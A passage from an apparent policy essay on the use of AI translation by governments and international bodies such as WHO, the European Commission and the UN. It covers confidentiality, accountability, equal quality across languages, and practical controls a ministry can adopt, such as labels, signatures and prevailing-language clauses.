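The World Health Organization's (WHO) rules depend on who will read or hear the translation. After its 2025 test, WHO limited AI interpretation to internal meetings. *Internal facing* (2026), a guidance entry for staff, permits AI translation of intranet pages, training materials and internal emails if WHO has an enterprise agreement with the supplier. Text translated only by AI should carry a disclaimer. Official communications, publications and documents for WHO's governing bodies need review and approval by its translation team.

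That seems to be the intention, but the wording is muddled. Read literally, the ban covers only the unreviewed use "for internal purposes" of tools without an enterprise agreement. Yet its examples include publications, which are not internal. Someone could argue that output from a tool with an agreement needs no review, even in a publication. WHO could remove the doubt with one sentence on which tools staff may use and another on which documents need review.

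The European Commission has more at stake than WHO, because every language version of an EU regulation is authentic. The Commission's 2023 guidelines told staff never to enter non-public information into online generative AI tools or copy the output directly into legally binding texts. Those guidelines covered public tools such as ChatGPT. The Commission's translation department is now developing its own LLM for all 24 official languages and adding AI tools to its translators' workflow, according to the Commission's *International cooperation in language services* (2026). An in-house model would remove most of the reason for keeping drafts away from AI, but staff would still have reason not to copy its output directly into law, because an unchecked sentence in a regulation binds people whichever system wrote it.

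Some national rules specify who is responsible for a translation and leave the choice of tool open. The US State Department requires a language officer to certify foreign-language texts before signature. This rule is older than LLMs but works just as well for a machine draft, because it applies to the finished text. Since 7 September 2026, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, which decides refugee claims, has held parties responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including documents they translated with AI. The board's *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI* adds that internal policies prohibit its staff from using AI to prepare or decide cases. Making the user responsible is hard on a refugee who can't read the translation, but much fairer to a foreign ministry, which can employ someone who can.

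### Savings and access

The simplest argument for AI translation is its low cost. ITCILO's *The Future of Conferences and Meetings in the United Nations System* (2023), a note from the training centre of the UN's labour agency, calls interpretation and translation major costs of international meetings. Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN's Treaty Section, told Deen that careful use of AI might be the "salvation" of an organisation so short of money. Kohona accepts that many staff would become redundant and wants a clear policy and training for the rest. The studies of post-editing support the claim that AI speeds up translation, at least for ordinary government documents.

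Access is a stronger argument for AI translation. The UN publishes its resolutions and other important documents in six languages, which do not include Portuguese or Swahili, and in informal talks new drafts often circulate only in English. Large delegations can bring their own translators, but for a mission of three people, the realistic alternative to machine translation is a tired diplomat reading a foreign language. Machine translation may be an improvement on that even with an error rate that would be unacceptable in an official text.

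### Accountability, confidentiality and equal quality

Accountability is harder with machine translation because a program can't explain its choices afterwards or answer for them. A person must take responsibility for the text, and the dispute at the UN is largely about whether that person has the means to do so. This may become harder over time because people learn to revise by translating. An organisation that stops recruiting translators, or has new ones only approve machine output, will eventually run out of people who can supervise the machine.

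A ban on AI tools does not necessarily protect confidential texts. Ian Richards, who heads the UN staff union in Geneva, told Deen that the IT department has banned platforms such as Claude and Gemini, but that many supervisors still expect staff to use AI. He said staff break the rules and pay for their own subscriptions, mostly to process information and data or to develop apps. But if the ban leads even a few of them to paste draft resolutions into personal accounts, those drafts lose the protection of any contract the UN could have negotiated. An organisation that bans public tools therefore needs to provide an approved one that staff want to use.

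Equal quality is the hardest condition to meet. In WHO's interpretation test, for example, output in Chinese scored well below output in English. The General Assembly recognises in resolution 80/234 that some languages benefit more than others from advances in technology. Suppose a new tool halves the time needed to produce a good French draft but saves no time in Arabic. Arabic readers get the same service as before, so the tool meets the condition that quality stay the same or improve. But if managers then raise the targets for every language, the Arabic translators have to work faster without help from the tool, and the quality of their work will probably fall.

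Separate targets for each language would avoid this. The organisation would also have to measure quality in each language by counting mistranslated duties, not by comparing metric scores. Moving the savings to the weaker languages is hard, because a French translator with time to spare can't revise Arabic. The organisation would have to spend the money on more Arabic translators, which is unlikely while it is cutting posts.

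The arguments for AI translation, savings and access, are strongest for texts that nobody would otherwise translate, such as overnight drafts that a small mission needs to read, while the arguments against it, accountability and equal quality, are strongest for official documents that other people will rely on. A ministry can therefore consistently encourage AI translation for reading and restrict it for anything the ministry publishes, sends or signs.

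### Controls a ministry can adopt

Most of the controls below are cheap, and a ministry could introduce them without waiting for an international agreement. Only the clause on the prevailing language and the exchange of glossaries need the other side's consent.

| Control | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| An approved tool under contract | Staff pasting confidential drafts into personal accounts | Translation errors |
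| A label on every machine translation | A reader taking it for an official text | Errors in the text, or readers who ignore the label |
| A record of the model, version, instructions and glossary | The same error surviving in other documents after someone has found it once | The first error |
| The source text beside the translation | Officials quoting a clause that nobody can check | Errors in clauses that nobody compares |
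| A named person who signs | An unchecked text passing as a checked one | A hasty check |
| A clause on which language prevails | A legal dispute between two equal texts | Officials acting on the other text before any dispute |
| Exchanged glossaries | Both sides using one term with different meanings | Disagreement about words that are not in the glossaries |
| A translator on each side | One side's version becoming the only one | Errors that both translators miss |

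A label at the top of a document is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a briefing, so it is better to mark each quoted clause as well, for example with "machine translation, not checked against the Chinese". Readers will soon stop noticing a warning that is the same on every document, so the label should also name the articles that someone has checked.

Labels are useful between governments too. On 4 November 2026 the Russian broadcaster Vesti quoted Kirill Logvinov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's department for international organisations, as saying that the UN Secretariat already uses AI for translation, "as far as we know". If a permanent member of the Security Council can't be sure of this, most other delegations probably can't either, and without labels delegations can't tell which texts to read more carefully.

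The record of the model and version helps a ministry trace errors. If a linguist finds that the system translated 应当 as "should" in a Chinese regulation, the ministry can list every other text that the same version translated with the same instructions and recheck that word in each. Without the record, it would have to recheck everything or assume the error was isolated.

Signing needs the most thought, because it can leave a translator taking the blame for other people's decisions, as Abdellaoui describes. One remedy is to have two people sign for different things. The reviewer lists and signs for the clauses he or she compared with the source. The manager signs for the choice of system, the deadline and the hours the reviewer had. If a serious error gets through because the reviewer had twenty minutes for ten pages, the form will show how much time was allowed.

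A clause on the prevailing language should also specify when that language prevails, which Article 33 of the Vienna Convention leaves open. For an agreement in Chinese and English, it might read: "Both texts are equally authentic. If a comparison of the texts shows any difference in meaning, the English text prevails." With this wording, a tribunal would go straight to the English text instead of first trying to reconcile the two. Parties who want a tribunal to try that first can write "any difference in meaning that interpretation does not remove". Since anyone can now produce a translation in seconds, it would be sensible to add that translations into other languages have no legal force, whether a person or an AI made them.

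Clauses that give one language version priority can be politically difficult. A government may refuse to rank its own language below the other side's, and choosing a third language, as Japan and Ethiopia did with French in 1957, means that both governments must work from a text in a foreign language. A priority clause also does not work for a deliberately ambiguous agreement, which each side accepts because its own version suits it. The parties may then prefer two equally authoritative texts, despite the risk of a later dispute. A political declaration with no legal force, such as the 1978 communiqué between the United States and China, can still name a reference text.

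Glossaries help most if the two sides exchange them before the first draft, as the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings and Tsinghua talks did outside any negotiation. Both governments can then give their translation systems the same equivalents, which removes many accidental differences between their working translations. Each government should keep its own notes private, though, since an entry such as "avoid this word, because it would cover our military systems" would show the other side which word to press for.

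Each government needs at least one person who reads both languages and works only for that side, even if each has its own AI system. If both governments use the same LLM, they may get the same mistake, and the agreement between their translations will make it look correct.

### Relying on the other side's interpreter

A government can lose this protection without using any AI. In May 2025 NBC News reported that President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, who does not speak Russian, had relied on the Kremlin's interpreters at three meetings with Vladimir Putin about ending the war in Ukraine. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow, called this a very bad idea. He said that when he had listened to both American and Russian interpreters at a meeting, their wording was never the same. The White House replied that Witkoff followed all security protocols.

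Relying on the Kremlin's interpreters was a failure even if they translated every sentence correctly. Witkoff could not check their work or follow what the Russian officials said to one another, and he had no American interpreter whose notes could support a written record of Putin's exact words. That record matters as much as the conversation in a negotiation where a phrase such as "security guarantees" can cover very different promises. An AI interpreter that the host chose and operated would have left Witkoff just as dependent on the Kremlin.

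Written texts carry the same risk, though it is less obvious. Governments often send a proposal in their own language with a courtesy translation in English. A ministry that reads only the English is relying on the other side's translator, much as Witkoff did. AI helps because it can translate the original in a few minutes, and a linguist can then start with the clauses where the two English versions differ. If the courtesy translation has "should" and the AI translation has "shall", the linguist can look up the original word before the delegation replies.
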